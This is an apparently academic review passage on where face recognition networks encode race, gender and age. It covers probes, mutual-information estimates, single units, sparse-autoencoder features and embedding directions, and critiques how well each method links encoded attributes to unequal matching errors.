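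## Which layers and units carry information about race, gender and age

Crowding describes how close together one group's faces lie, but not how well the network separates the groups. It separates them well enough that a simple classifier can often tell a person's gender, race and rough age from the embedding alone, although nobody trained the network to record them. Researchers have traced these attributes through the layers and down to single units, partly to find where unequal errors begin. Most of these studies show where an attribute is present but don't test whether it affects which faces match.

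### Probes and similarity

The most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a layer's activations. Researchers train it on some labelled photographs and test it on others. If it does better than chance on the test photographs, the layer carries information about the attribute or about something correlated with it. In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, few men wear lipstick, so a probe for gender may be detecting make-up.

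A failed probe shows much less than a successful one. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Identity* that the pattern may be too complicated for the probe, or the training photographs too few. Success on the training photographs alone also shows little. A linear probe, which only weights and adds activations, can fit almost any labels, even random ones, if the layer has more activations than there are training photographs.

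*Bias, awareness, and ignorance in deep-learning-based face recognition* (Wehrli, Hertweck and colleagues, 2021) defines a network's "awareness" of an attribute by the simplest classifier that can predict it from the embedding. Awareness is high if a classifier with few parameters is enough, and absent if no classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing.

Unlike a probe, representational similarity analysis needs no training. Researchers correlate a layer's activations for pairs of faces and check whether the correlations are higher within demographic groups than between them. This shows whether the attribute affects the layer's overall pattern of activations, but it can miss an attribute that only a few units carry, which a probe would find.

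### Race in the layers of VGG-Face

Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, used the similarity between response patterns to trace information about race through the layers of VGG-Face, the network Tian and colleagues used to study crowding. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers (Conv) and three fully connected layers (Fc), in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. They tested it with 540 photographs of men, 180 each of Asian, Black and white faces.

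For each face, Wang and colleagues took its average correlation with other faces of the same race and subtracted its average correlation with faces of other races. The table gives the t value (the average difference divided by its standard error) for each race in selected layers.

| Layer | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1.1 (first) | 53.7 | 31.0 | 34.3 |
| Conv3.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 | 50.6 |
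| Conv4.1 | −3.8 | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Conv5.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 53.4 |
| Conv5.3 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 105.9 |
| Fc6 | 185.2 | 177.9 | 120.3 |
| Fc7 | 200.9 | 129.3 | 94.4 |
| Fc8 (last) | 171.6 | 177.7 | 158.9 |

With 180 faces, a t value of 13.4 means an average difference of one standard deviation. So for Asian faces, the average difference is about 4 standard deviations in the first layer, slightly below zero at Conv4.1, and 15 at Fc7.

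The two peaks probably have different origins. The first layers respond to edges, colour and brightness, so faces can produce similar responses there because they share skin tone and hair, or lighting and background. The photographs came from three face-matching tasks, one for each race, and any difference in how the tasks' photographs were taken would add to the effect. The last layers hold features that were selected during training for telling people apart. Race is the same in every photograph of a person, so features that help to identify people tend to carry information about race, which Wang and colleagues describe as an important cue to identity. Running the same photographs through an untrained copy of VGG-Face would test this explanation. If it is right, the first peak should remain and the second should shrink.

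Despite the dip at Conv4.1, information about race must still be present there in a form that this measure misses. Each layer of VGG-Face receives only the output of the layer before it, and by a theorem called the data processing inequality, a layer cannot recover information that an earlier one discarded.

A group whose faces vary unusually widely in some layer could produce such a dip. Suppose each face's activations are scaled to length 1, and the average for Asian faces has length 0.60 while the average for another group has length 0.70. If the cosine of the angle between the two averages is 0.98, the average similarity is 0.36 between Asian faces, 0.41 between Asian faces and the other group, and 0.49 within the other group. Asian faces are then less similar to each other than to the other group, but a probe could still use the difference between the two averages.

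Wang and colleagues also measured how well each layer's correlations sort faces by race. They took the probability (AUC) that a randomly chosen face of the target race scores higher than one of another race, and converted it to d′, the measure of separation introduced earlier:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. Race was easiest to detect in the fully connected layers. From Conv3.2 to Conv5.3, white faces were easier to pick out than Asian or Black faces.

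Identity was also easiest to read in the fully connected layers, with a peak at Fc7. On 45 same-person and 45 different-person pairs for each race, the network separated the two kinds of pair best for white faces, next best for Black faces and worst for Asian faces. The t values at Fc7 follow the reverse order, but this is weak evidence that encoding race more strongly makes people harder to identify. Three groups would fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in six, and at Fc8 the t value is higher for Black faces than for Asian faces. The t values also partly measure crowding, because same-race similarity rises when a group's faces are crowded together.

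Seventy Asian and 70 white people had judged the same pairs of faces. The similarities the network computed at layer Fc7 predicted both groups' judgements better for white faces than for Asian or Black ones. The difference must therefore come from the network or the photographs, not from the viewers' own race.

### What training keeps

If identity training selects for attributes that stay constant in a person, it should preserve information about gender and suppress information about head angle. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks for information about sex, age, identity and yaw (how far the head is turned to the side), but not race.

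Their measure, expressivity, estimates the mutual information between a layer's activations F and an attribute A:

I(F; A) = D_KL(P_FA ‖ P_F ⊗ P_A)

The mutual information between activations and an attribute is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were unrelated. It is zero if the activations reveal nothing about the attribute. Unlike classification accuracy, it also applies to continuous attributes such as age.

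Nobody can calculate this directly for hundreds of activations, so Dhar and colleagues trained a second network T to estimate it. T receives a face's activations with either the true attribute value or one shuffled from another face, and outputs a number. Training maximises

(average of T over true pairs) − log(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

If T cannot distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, the highest value it can reach is 0. In theory, the maximum is a lower bound on the mutual information, because a better T might reach a higher value.

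The earlier layers expressed sex, age and yaw strongly and identity weakly. By the final layer, identity had risen sharply, sex and yaw were at their lowest, and age was still high. During training, the expressivity of sex, age and yaw in the final layer peaked within the first 25,000 steps in one network and the first 40,000 in the other. Yaw then fell quickly, while sex and age declined only slightly. This fits the idea that training removes information that varies between photographs of the same person.

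Dhar and colleagues also rank age, then sex, then yaw by their importance for recognition, but expressivity cannot support that ranking. They mention three reasons for age's high score. First, an attribute with two equally common values can have a mutual information of at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while age in years can have much more. Second, the test photographs of each person mostly came from a short period, so age partly identified the person. Third, the age labels came from another network that judged appearance.

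Expressivity depends on how easily a second network can find the information as well as how much there is. In one network, the expressivity of yaw fell from 1.23 to 0.59 between the last pooling layer and the final layer, but the error of a simple linear prediction of yaw barely changed, from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. The expressivity of identity rose between the same two layers. The final layer is calculated entirely from the pooling layer, so it cannot contain more information about identity, but it can make that information easier to find.

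### Predicting gender from one unit

In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) looked for individual units that carry information about an attribute. They trained six ResNet50 face recognition networks from different random starts and tested them on the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA. Because some layers had more than 800,000 activations, they first compressed each layer to the eight numbers that best predicted the attribute. They then scored each unit by how much it contributed to those numbers and trained probes on only the highest-scoring units.

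| Attribute | Best single unit | Best whole layer | Networks retrained on the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Glasses | 96.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Hat | 96.3% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

The output of a single unit, out of many thousands, predicts gender almost as well as a network trained to do so. CelebA has no race labels, so the experiment does not show whether any unit does the same for race.

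The best unit for an attribute may respond weakly to it. For each of the best units for glasses, Diniz and Schwartz averaged the 100 faces that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least. For some units, glasses appeared in the average of the least activating faces. Weak activations can therefore mark a group as clearly as strong ones, which is another reason not to read the activation ratio as a measure of how well a network represents a group.

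Single units were most informative in the middle layers. In the first layers, each unit covers too small a patch of the face, and Diniz and Schwartz suggest that in the last layers the information spreads over many units. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) found this spreading in a network's final face codes. There, 71.5% of units responded differently to men and women, but gender explained only 0.45% of the variance in an average unit's responses and 4.1% in the best unit's. If men and women are equally common and the responses follow bell curves, the best unit alone would predict gender correctly about 58% of the time. All the units together predicted it with 91.1% accuracy.

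The way networks compare faces may explain the contrast between embeddings and middle layers. No single number in an embedding has a fixed role in matching, so nothing in training favors representing gender in just one of them. In the middle layers, ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes individual units matter more. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an embedding as a few active features, are one way to look for attributes that no single number carries.

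### What the embedding stores

Terhörst and colleagues tested how well face embeddings predict 113 attributes, 40 from CelebA and 73 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a smaller collection of about 13,000 photographs. They took the embeddings from two recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, and trained a multi-layer classifier to predict all the attributes in a collection at once. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives faces with and without the attribute equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

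| Attribute | Collection | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | CelebA | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Male | LFW | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Asian | LFW | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | LFW | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| White | LFW | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Young | CelebA | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Senior | LFW | 99.6% | 83.9% |

ArcFace's lower race figures are not enough to conclude that it stores much less about race than FaceNet. For gender, the same ArcFace network gives 98.4% on CelebA but 83.9% on LFW, so its embeddings can carry gender clearly even when a classifier trained on LFW reads it poorly. The race classifier may have failed in the same way. Terhörst and colleagues attribute ArcFace's lower figures to the small amount of training data and the more complicated patterns that ArcFace's margin produces.

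The high FaceNet figures on LFW may be inflated. LFW's attribute labels came from an automatic classifier, and Terhörst and colleagues discarded 51.7% of them as unclear. The remaining faces were probably easier to classify.

A classifier predicted 39 attributes with more than 90% accuracy on all photographs, and another 35 with more than 90% accuracy on the half where it was most confident. Hairstyle, beards and accessories were among the easiest to predict, although a recognition system should ignore them. The shape of the nose and the area around the eyes, which change less, were harder. How easily a classifier can predict an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how useful the attribute is for recognition.

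### How attributes change the distances between faces

A matching decision depends on the distance between two embeddings, which a probe does not measure. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) examined these distances directly. The study tested five networks, including FaceNet and two versions of ArcFace, on a cleaned part of CelebA with 1,965 people and about 30 photographs of each.

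For each value of an attribute, such as smiling and not smiling, they kept at most one photograph per person and drew equally many faces. They then collected the distances between faces that share the value and the distances between faces that differ in it, and compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

KS = maxₓ |F_same(x) − F_different(x)|

F(x) is the share of distances that are at most x. If 55% of same-value pairs lie within a distance of 0.95 but 45% of different-value pairs do, the gap at that point is 0.10. KS is the largest such gap. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

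Most attributes produced a statistically significant difference. The test overstates the significance, because the almost 500,000 distances come from only 1,000 faces and are far from independent. The KS statistic is more informative, and it was well below 1 for every attribute. No attribute, including gender, divided the faces into separate clusters as identity does. A two-dimensional plot in the same paper shows men and women clearly separated, but such plots distort distances.

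They also tested whether the attributes with the most influence are those that stay constant in a person. If a share p of someone's photographs has the attribute, its entropy for that person is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how much an attribute varies across one person's photographs. It is 1 for smiling if the person smiles in half of them, and 0 for gender if the person is labelled male in all of them. Averaged over people, entropy had a rank correlation with KS of between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five networks. Attributes that varied less tended to affect the distances more, which agrees with what Dhar and colleagues saw during training.

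KS was generally higher in FaceNet than in ArcFace, so attributes had more influence on FaceNet's distances. The two networks differed in both their training photographs and their losses, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

### Measuring invariance within one person

Leroy and colleagues also studied how a network treats changes to a single person's face. The difficulty is that attributes have no common scale, since no amount of ageing equals a given change in lighting. Their solution is to ignore how far an embedding moves and record only its direction. For a small change in the attribute, v(e) is the direction in which embedding e moves, scaled to length 1. The invariance energy is then

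E(ε) = average of [1 − v(e) · v(e′)]

over pairs of the person's embeddings e and e′ that lie within a distance ε of each other. If ageing moves all nearby embeddings the same way, the energy is 0. If they move at right angles to each other on average, it is 1, and the maximum is 2.

High energy is meant to show that the network has learned to ignore the attribute. Leroy and colleagues conjecture that a network does this by crumpling the corresponding direction, so that neighbouring points move in unrelated directions. They checked this on a small network that sorted 750 points into three classes. Each point had six coordinates, only two of which helped with the sorting. The four useless coordinates had clearly higher energy.

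For faces, researchers used an image generator to create 40 artificial people and varied eight properties one at a time, including age, head angle, hair colour and illumination. FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace all had the highest energies for simple properties such as contrast and illumination, and the lowest for head angle and age. The researchers then retrained ArcFace and AdaFace on images that varied a single property. The energy for each property rose most in the version trained on that property, so the measure responds to what a network has learned.

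The result for head angle seems to conflict with that of Dhar and colleagues, who found that yaw was the least expressed attribute in the final layer. But the two studies used different networks and measured different things. Expressivity estimates how well one can predict yaw across photographs of many people, whereas energy reflects whether turning one person's head moves nearby embeddings in a consistent direction. A consistent movement gives a low energy even if it is much smaller than the differences between people.

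The measure's main weakness for explaining errors is that it ignores how far embeddings move. If a change moves every embedding by a tiny amount in the same direction, the energy is 0 and the network counts as highly sensitive, even though no matching decision changes. Large, erratic movements count as invariance, even though they could cause false non-matches.

The energy experiments covered age but not race or gender, because the method could not vary those while keeping the person the same. The method could still be useful for comparing groups. For example, if a network were less invariant to lighting for dark-skinned people, that might help explain a difference in false non-matches. Leroy and colleagues report averages over all 40 artificial people, so their results can't be used to check this.

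### Intersectional groups in general image classifiers

Race, gender and age may also interact. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) divided the FairFace photographs into 126 groups, one for each combination of seven races, nine age ranges and two genders. They studied general image classifiers rather than face recognition networks. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of animals, objects and scenes.

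Krug and Stober's linear probes reached high accuracy on the training photographs in the middle layers, but did not generalise to new ones. They conclude that the layers encode the groups, but not in a form general enough for a linear probe. The training accuracy is weak support for this, because a linear probe could have fitted random groups about as well. There were at most 115 training photographs per group, or about 14,500 in total, and many layers supplied more activations per photograph than there were photographs.

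Their second method gives better evidence. It averages the activations of each group, subtracts the overall average and displays the result as a coloured map. The maps differed most by age and changed gradually from one age range to the next. The maps for men and women differed mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyle, make-up and facial hair differ most. Krug, Olson and Stober had compared such maps with maps of randomly chosen groups in an earlier study of one of these classifiers, *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*. The differences by race, gender and age were stronger than those between random groups.

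These classifiers are mainly useful as a comparison for face recognition networks. Their activations differ by age, race and gender even though they never learned to tell people apart, so finding such differences in a face recognition network does not show that identity training caused them.

### Encoded and used

Krug and Stober, like other researchers, use "bias" to mean the ability to distinguish groups. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) uses the Calinski–Harabasz (CH) index to measure how distinctly the embeddings cluster by race. The index compares the distances between clusters with the distances inside them, and the paper treats a higher value as more bias. But a network can encode race clearly and still have the same error rate for every group.

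Later layers may discard what earlier layers encode, as they partly do with the angle of the head, so an attribute found in an earlier layer may not affect the similarity scores. Every number in the embedding enters the cosine similarity, so for an attribute encoded there, the question is how much it changes the scores, and for whom.

Suppose one direction in the embedding separates two equally large groups, A and B. All embeddings have length 1, and positions along this direction average +0.10 in group A and −0.10 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A probe that checks which side of zero a face lies on is right 97.7% of the time. On average, the direction adds 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 to the similarity of two people from the same group and subtracts 0.01 from the similarity of two people from different groups.

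If both groups shift by 0.05 in the same direction, to +0.05 and −0.15, they stay equally far apart, so a probe with its boundary at −0.05 is as accurate as before. But the direction now adds 0.0025 to scores within group A and 0.0225 to scores within group B. The table assumes that the rest of the embedding gives pairs of different people an average score of 0.05, that total scores have a standard deviation of 0.07, and that the threshold is 0.30.

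| Average positions of A and B | Probe accuracy | FMR, group A | FMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 and −0.10 | 97.7% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3,300 |
| +0.05 and −0.15 | 97.7% | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,700 |

Both networks carry the group information, but the first has no gap in false matches, while in the second one group's false match rate is almost three times the other's. The probe and the CH index can't distinguish the two networks because both measures depend on how far apart the groups are, not on where they lie. In the first network, the group information still makes false matches within a group about three times as common as false matches between groups, but this effect is equal for both groups.

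Conversely, a linear probe may find no difference between two groups with the same average embedding, even if one group's embeddings vary along fewer directions. That group's scores will spread more widely, and it will have more false matches.

Showing that a network uses an attribute requires an intervention. Wehrli and colleagues removed the directions that separate the groups' average embeddings, and accuracy barely changed. The networks still made fewer errors on white people, according to *Unequal treatment through facial recognition procedures*, a summary from the researchers' university, ZHAW.

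## Features and directions that respond to particular groups

Sparse autoencoders split embeddings into thousands of features without researchers having to name an attribute in advance, as they must with a probe. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Some features respond mainly to faces of one race, gender or age. Researchers have also used simpler methods to find directions in the embedding space that do the same.

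### Why one number can have several meanings

An embedding has about 512 numbers, but faces differ in far more ways than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more attributes than the embedding has numbers by giving each attribute its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

An embedding with only two numbers can represent three attributes if few of them are present at once. Suppose a beard adds (1, 0), glasses add (−0.5, 0.87) and a hat adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first number alone is ambiguous, because −0.5 could mean glasses or a hat, but the two numbers together identify the attribute. A face with all three attributes would have the embedding (0, 0), the same as a face with none.

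A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large collection of embeddings. Its encoder turns an embedding **x** into a much longer list **z** that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from that list:

**z** = TopK(W_enc(**x** − **b**))

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and **b** is a learned offset. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each position in **z** is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the embedding space. The decoder adds up K directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimizes the squared error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖².

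An older design uses ReLU instead of TopK and penalizes the sum of the activations, but this penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, in language models, TopK gave a better trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features.

This training does not use demographic labels. Researchers choose the number of features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and the learned directions are only candidates for the ones the network uses.

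### Group features in FaceMINT

*Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rot and Grm, 2024) was an early attempt to apply sparse autoencoders to face embeddings. *FaceMINT*, a larger follow-up study by Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 65,536 features, on two networks. These were AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer, which compares patches of the image with each other. The photographs came from Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million.

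Rot and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder that were active on between 0.001% and 0.1% of the photographs. They discarded features that responded to a single person. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that most strongly activated each remaining feature, and a feature received a label only if they agreed on it. Four of the 16 feature labels in the paper name a race, gender or age, and all four belong to features from AdaFace. Rot and colleagues checked these labels with automatic classifiers and with a survey of 89 people, who described the photographs in their own words.

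| Label | Classifier results for the top 256 photographs | Different people shown | Survey agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 239 aged 0–2, 17 aged 3–9 | 122 | 97.7% |
| Young male Asians | 250 Asian, 244 male, all under 30 | 50 | 95.5% |
| Older men, beards | All 60 or over | 65 | 97.7% |
| Bald white men | 172 white | 246 | 97.7% |

The survey shows that the labels describe the top photographs well. It is weaker evidence of what the features respond to in general, since a feature may be active on thousands of other photographs. Some of the top sets also contain few different people. One person accounts for 47 of the 256 photographs for "Young male Asians" and 77 of those for "Older men, beards", so these features may partly respond to a handful of individuals and people who look like them.

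Editing the photographs gives stronger evidence about what activates a feature. When Rot and colleagues removed the beards from 16 photographs, the average activation of "Older men, beards" fell from 1.67 to zero. Adding hair to photographs of 16 bald white men reduced the activation of "Bald white men" from 0.47 to 0.02. A feature with a demographic label can therefore depend on hair. Age also seems to matter for "Older men, beards", because the photographs that activated it least included younger men with beards. No edit changed anyone's race, gender or age, and the paper reports no edits for "Young male Asians" or "Infants".

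Another feature responds to the bindi, a mark that many South Asian women wear on the forehead. Editing it out of 62 photographs lowered the feature's activation from 1.73 to 0.39. The edited photographs had an average similarity of 0.58 to their originals, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If these similarities followed a bell curve, about 6% would fall below the AdaFace threshold of 0.25 that Rot and colleagues use. A woman who wears a bindi in only one of two photographs might be harder to match, although the editing may have caused part of the drop in similarity.

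Rot and colleagues conclude that the features are highly disentangled because the number of active features usually fell by about one after an edit. But that count can stay nearly the same when many features switch on and about as many others switch off. Removing a beard left an average similarity of 0.73, or an angle of 43 degrees, so the edit may have changed much more than one small component of the embedding.

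### Searching for a named concept with SCOUT

Manual inspection can cover only a small sample of 65,536 features. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) automates the search, so a user can type a description such as "bald person" and get the matching features. The paper applies the method to four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, trained with three margin losses.

The first step is to train an autoencoder with 8,192 features for each network, again on Glint360K. An average of 32 features are active per face. Training enforces this average across each batch of photographs, so a face that needs more than 32 features can use them.

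Next, SCOUT needs examples of the concept. It gets them from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions that scores how well a text fits a picture. For "bald", the matching descriptions include "hairless head" and the opposing ones include "thick hair". SCOUT takes the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest. The selectivity of feature n is then

Sₙ = (share of photographs with the concept that activate n) − (share of those without it that activate n)

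Suppose a user searches for "beard" and finds these three features:

| Invented feature | Active with a beard | Active without | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beards of any kind | 922 of 1,024 | 51 of 1,024 | 0.85 |
| Grey beards | 410 of 1,024 | 0 of 1,024 | 0.40 |
| Adult faces | 973 of 1,024 | 717 of 1,024 | 0.25 |

The score ranks the general beard feature first and the grey-beard feature much lower, although the grey-beard feature is never active on a face without a beard. A search for a broad demographic group could therefore miss features that respond to only part of the group, such as its oldest members.

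For each of the ten most selective features, SCOUT collects the 10,000 photographs that activate it most, one per person, and discards the feature unless CLIP assigns the concept to at least 80% of them. This can catch a feature that responds to something merely common in the group. If a feature for straight black hair were active on 90% of East Asian examples and 10% of the others, its selectivity would be 0.80. It would fail this check if only 6,000 of the 10,000 people were East Asian, but pass if 8,500 were.

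The 80% requirement is also easier to meet for common attributes. If three-quarters of the people in the collection were men, a feature unrelated to gender would reach about 75% agreement for "man" and 25% for "woman". Comparing each result with the attribute's overall frequency would correct for this.

### Editing an embedding along a feature

The final step tests a feature by adding its direction **d**, scaled to length 1, to a face's embedding:

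**x**′ = (**x** + α**d**) / ‖**x** + α**d**‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and the division restores the embedding to length 1. A decoder network turns the edited embedding back into a picture, and CLIP scores the picture with descriptions that SCOUT did not use to find the feature. The gain is the rise in this score. Todorov and colleagues also measure the similarity between the edited and original embeddings, and compare the results with those of StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit the picture first and then compute a new embedding. Each cell gives the largest gain reached by at least 10% of the photograph-network combinations, then the similarity at that gain.

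| Edit | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.66 |
| Smiling | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.47 |
| East Asian | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.46 |

The "East Asian" edit moved the embedding further than the eyeglasses edit, even though it had a smaller visible effect. This suggests that ethnicity is more closely tied to identity in these networks than eyeglasses are, as one would expect if training favours attributes that stay constant in a person.

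SCOUT's own figures are weak support for this, because its similarity mostly reflects the size of the edit. If **d** is at right angles to **x**, the similarity is

1 / √(1 + α²)

whatever the feature means. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to α = 0.48, and 0.76 to α = 0.86. The low gain might only mean that the network spreads ethnicity over several features, so that one of them changes little. The picture-editing methods provide better evidence because the recognition network processes the edited face afresh. With StyleCLIP, the "East Asian" edit left a similarity of just 0.12, far below the other three. With W+ Adapter it was about as low as for smiling, at a smaller gain.

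*TEMPER* (2026), a method for removing attributes from embeddings, shows a similar pattern for gender. One setting cut gender prediction accuracy from 96% to 57%. The share of same-person pairs accepted fell from 97.6% to 94.2% on one test set, but from 96.8% to 75.4% on RFW.

### Feature edits and recognition errors

Todorov and colleagues also measured how edits affect recognition. They moved one photograph of each LFW pair along each feature in turn, at α = 1, and kept the threshold that gave a false match rate of 1% before the edits. The false non-match rate rose by at most 0.50 percentage points, from 0.23% to 0.73%. They conclude that the edits leave verification essentially unchanged.

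That worst case is a threefold increase. The threshold is also very loose. An edit of this strength multiplies a typical same-person score by about 0.71, so a pair that scored 0.40 would score 0.28. If different-person scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07, as in the crowding example, the pair would still match at a 1% FMR, where the threshold is 0.21, but not at an FMR of 1 in 16,000, where the threshold is 0.32.

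The paper doesn't report error rates by group or false match rates after the edits, so its results can't show whether any feature contributes to the error gap. A group feature could contribute by giving everyone in the group a shared component, as in the earlier example of a direction that separates two groups. Moving only one photograph of a same-person pair doesn't test this possibility.

### Directions without a sparse autoencoder

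Researchers can also use older statistical tools to look for meaningful directions in the embedding space. In 2024, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues introduced three ways to do this and tried them on three networks in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*.

The first isolates one part of the face. From 163 portraits, they blended the nose, eyes or lower face of each person into everyone else's face. For each face that received these parts, they subtracted the average of its blended embeddings, which left only the variation due to the swapped part. Principal component analysis then found the directions **v** along which the embeddings varied most, by solving

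C**v** = λ**v**

where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and λ is the amount of variation along **v**.

The leading directions looked similar in all three networks. The first direction for the nose was its length. For the eyes, the first was how sunken or shadowed they looked, followed by eyebrow thickness and iris colour. For the lower face, facial hair came first, ahead of the cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth. Plesh and colleagues suggest that eye shadow and facial hair may contribute to differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but they did not compare groups. They interpreted the directions by looking at decoded pictures of a single test face.

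The other two methods need labelled photographs. One subtracts the average embedding of neutral faces from the average embedding of faces with some attribute:

**d** = average with the attribute − average of neutral faces

The other method fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the embedding and uses its coefficients as the direction. Plesh and colleagues applied both methods to pose, lighting and expression, but the same subtraction would give a direction for any demographic group.

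Embeddings do not always move in a straight line as an attribute changes. The average embeddings for five head angles formed a horseshoe in all three networks, and those for different lighting angles formed a circle in the ArcFace network. Age could also follow a curve, and a single "older" direction would then fit some ages better than others.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

All the methods that start from a label can only find groups that the label defines. Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, avoided this limitation with an algorithm called LatentAlign. It starts from a small set of similar faces and averages their embeddings, giving each person equal weight, to obtain a direction **v**. It then adds the photograph whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to **v**, recalculates the average, and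 repeats until no remaining photograph's similarity reaches a chosen threshold τ. The groups it finds can combine ethnicity, age, clothing and style of photograph.

Serna describes four groups from RFW, each with about 100 to 140 photographs, and compares them with groups selected by attribute labels, which five vision-language models assigned by majority vote. The table shows false match rates for ArcFace at the threshold where the rate over the whole data set is 0.1%.

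| Group | Selected by labels | Found by LatentAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Older Indian men in turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 14.5% | 31.8% |

The second column is higher in every row, and the same is true of the three other networks Serna tested. Part of the difference comes from the method, which selects faces because they are similar. If every face has a similarity of τ to the group's direction and the faces are otherwise unrelated, the average score between two of them is τ², or 0.16 for τ = 0.40, one of the values Serna used on CelebA. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 and average 0.05 in the whole data set, such a group has an FMR of about 6% at the 0.1% threshold, regardless of who is in it. The algorithm also finds many groups, and Serna's comparisons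 focus on the worst.

The first column is better evidence of a real difference, because its labels do not depend on similarity in the embedding space. A random sample of faces had an FMR of 0.57%, though why this is so far above 0.1% is unclear. Older Indian men in turbans had about 27 times the random sample's rate, and roughly three times the rate of young Indian women. An average for all "Indian" faces in RFW would hide the difference between these two groups.

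The last group also shows how a photograph's style can help define a group. The labels have no category for black-and-white pictures, so the labelled group contains Chinese men with moustaches in any kind of photograph. The labelled group's FMR is less than half that of the LatentAlign group, but it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the lack of colour and how much from selecting similar faces. Serna acknowledges that the method cannot separate attributes from lighting, pose or resolution.

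To check what the directions represent, Serna moved 1,000 CelebA faces along the one for blonde white women and decoded the results into pictures. A classifier increasingly labelled the pictures as blond, young, female and white, while its scores for hats stayed the same. Moving men's faces towards a group of women changed their apparent gender, but moving women's faces towards a group of men did not. With one of the two decoders, faces also looked younger after a move in either direction.

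### Incomplete features and uncertain labels

SCOUT's features describe only part of each embedding. The similarity between the original and rebuilt embeddings averaged between 0.77 and 0.83 in the four networks. The published squared error, 0.0006 to 0.0008, is evidently an average over the embedding's 512 numbers. The average square of those numbers is 1/512, or about 0.002, so the features miss roughly 31% to 41% of the embedding's squared length. The missing part may include details that distinguish people of the same group. Todorov and colleagues chose a small set of features for fast searching, and their edits keep the missing part because they start from the original embedding. They do not report whether reconstruction is worse for some groups.

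FaceMINT rebuilt embeddings almost perfectly, but three of its four demographic features come from an autoencoder with about 940 active features per face, while the embedding has only 512 numbers. Any 512 independent directions can rebuild an embedding exactly if weighted suitably, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that these features match the ones the network uses.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares learned directions with the true ones in synthetic data, but notes that in real networks the true ones are unknown. Researchers there have to check learned directions using reconstruction, labels and the effects of edits.

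Feature labels are least reliable when attributes occur together. Reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always appear together in the data, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In a collection where nearly everyone in a turban is an Indian man, an autoencoder may learn one feature for both, and an examiner could equally well label it "turban" or "Indian man". Leroy and colleagues found that hair colour and image contrast also shape the embedding space, so a feature that seems to follow ethnicity may follow hairstyle or lighting instead.

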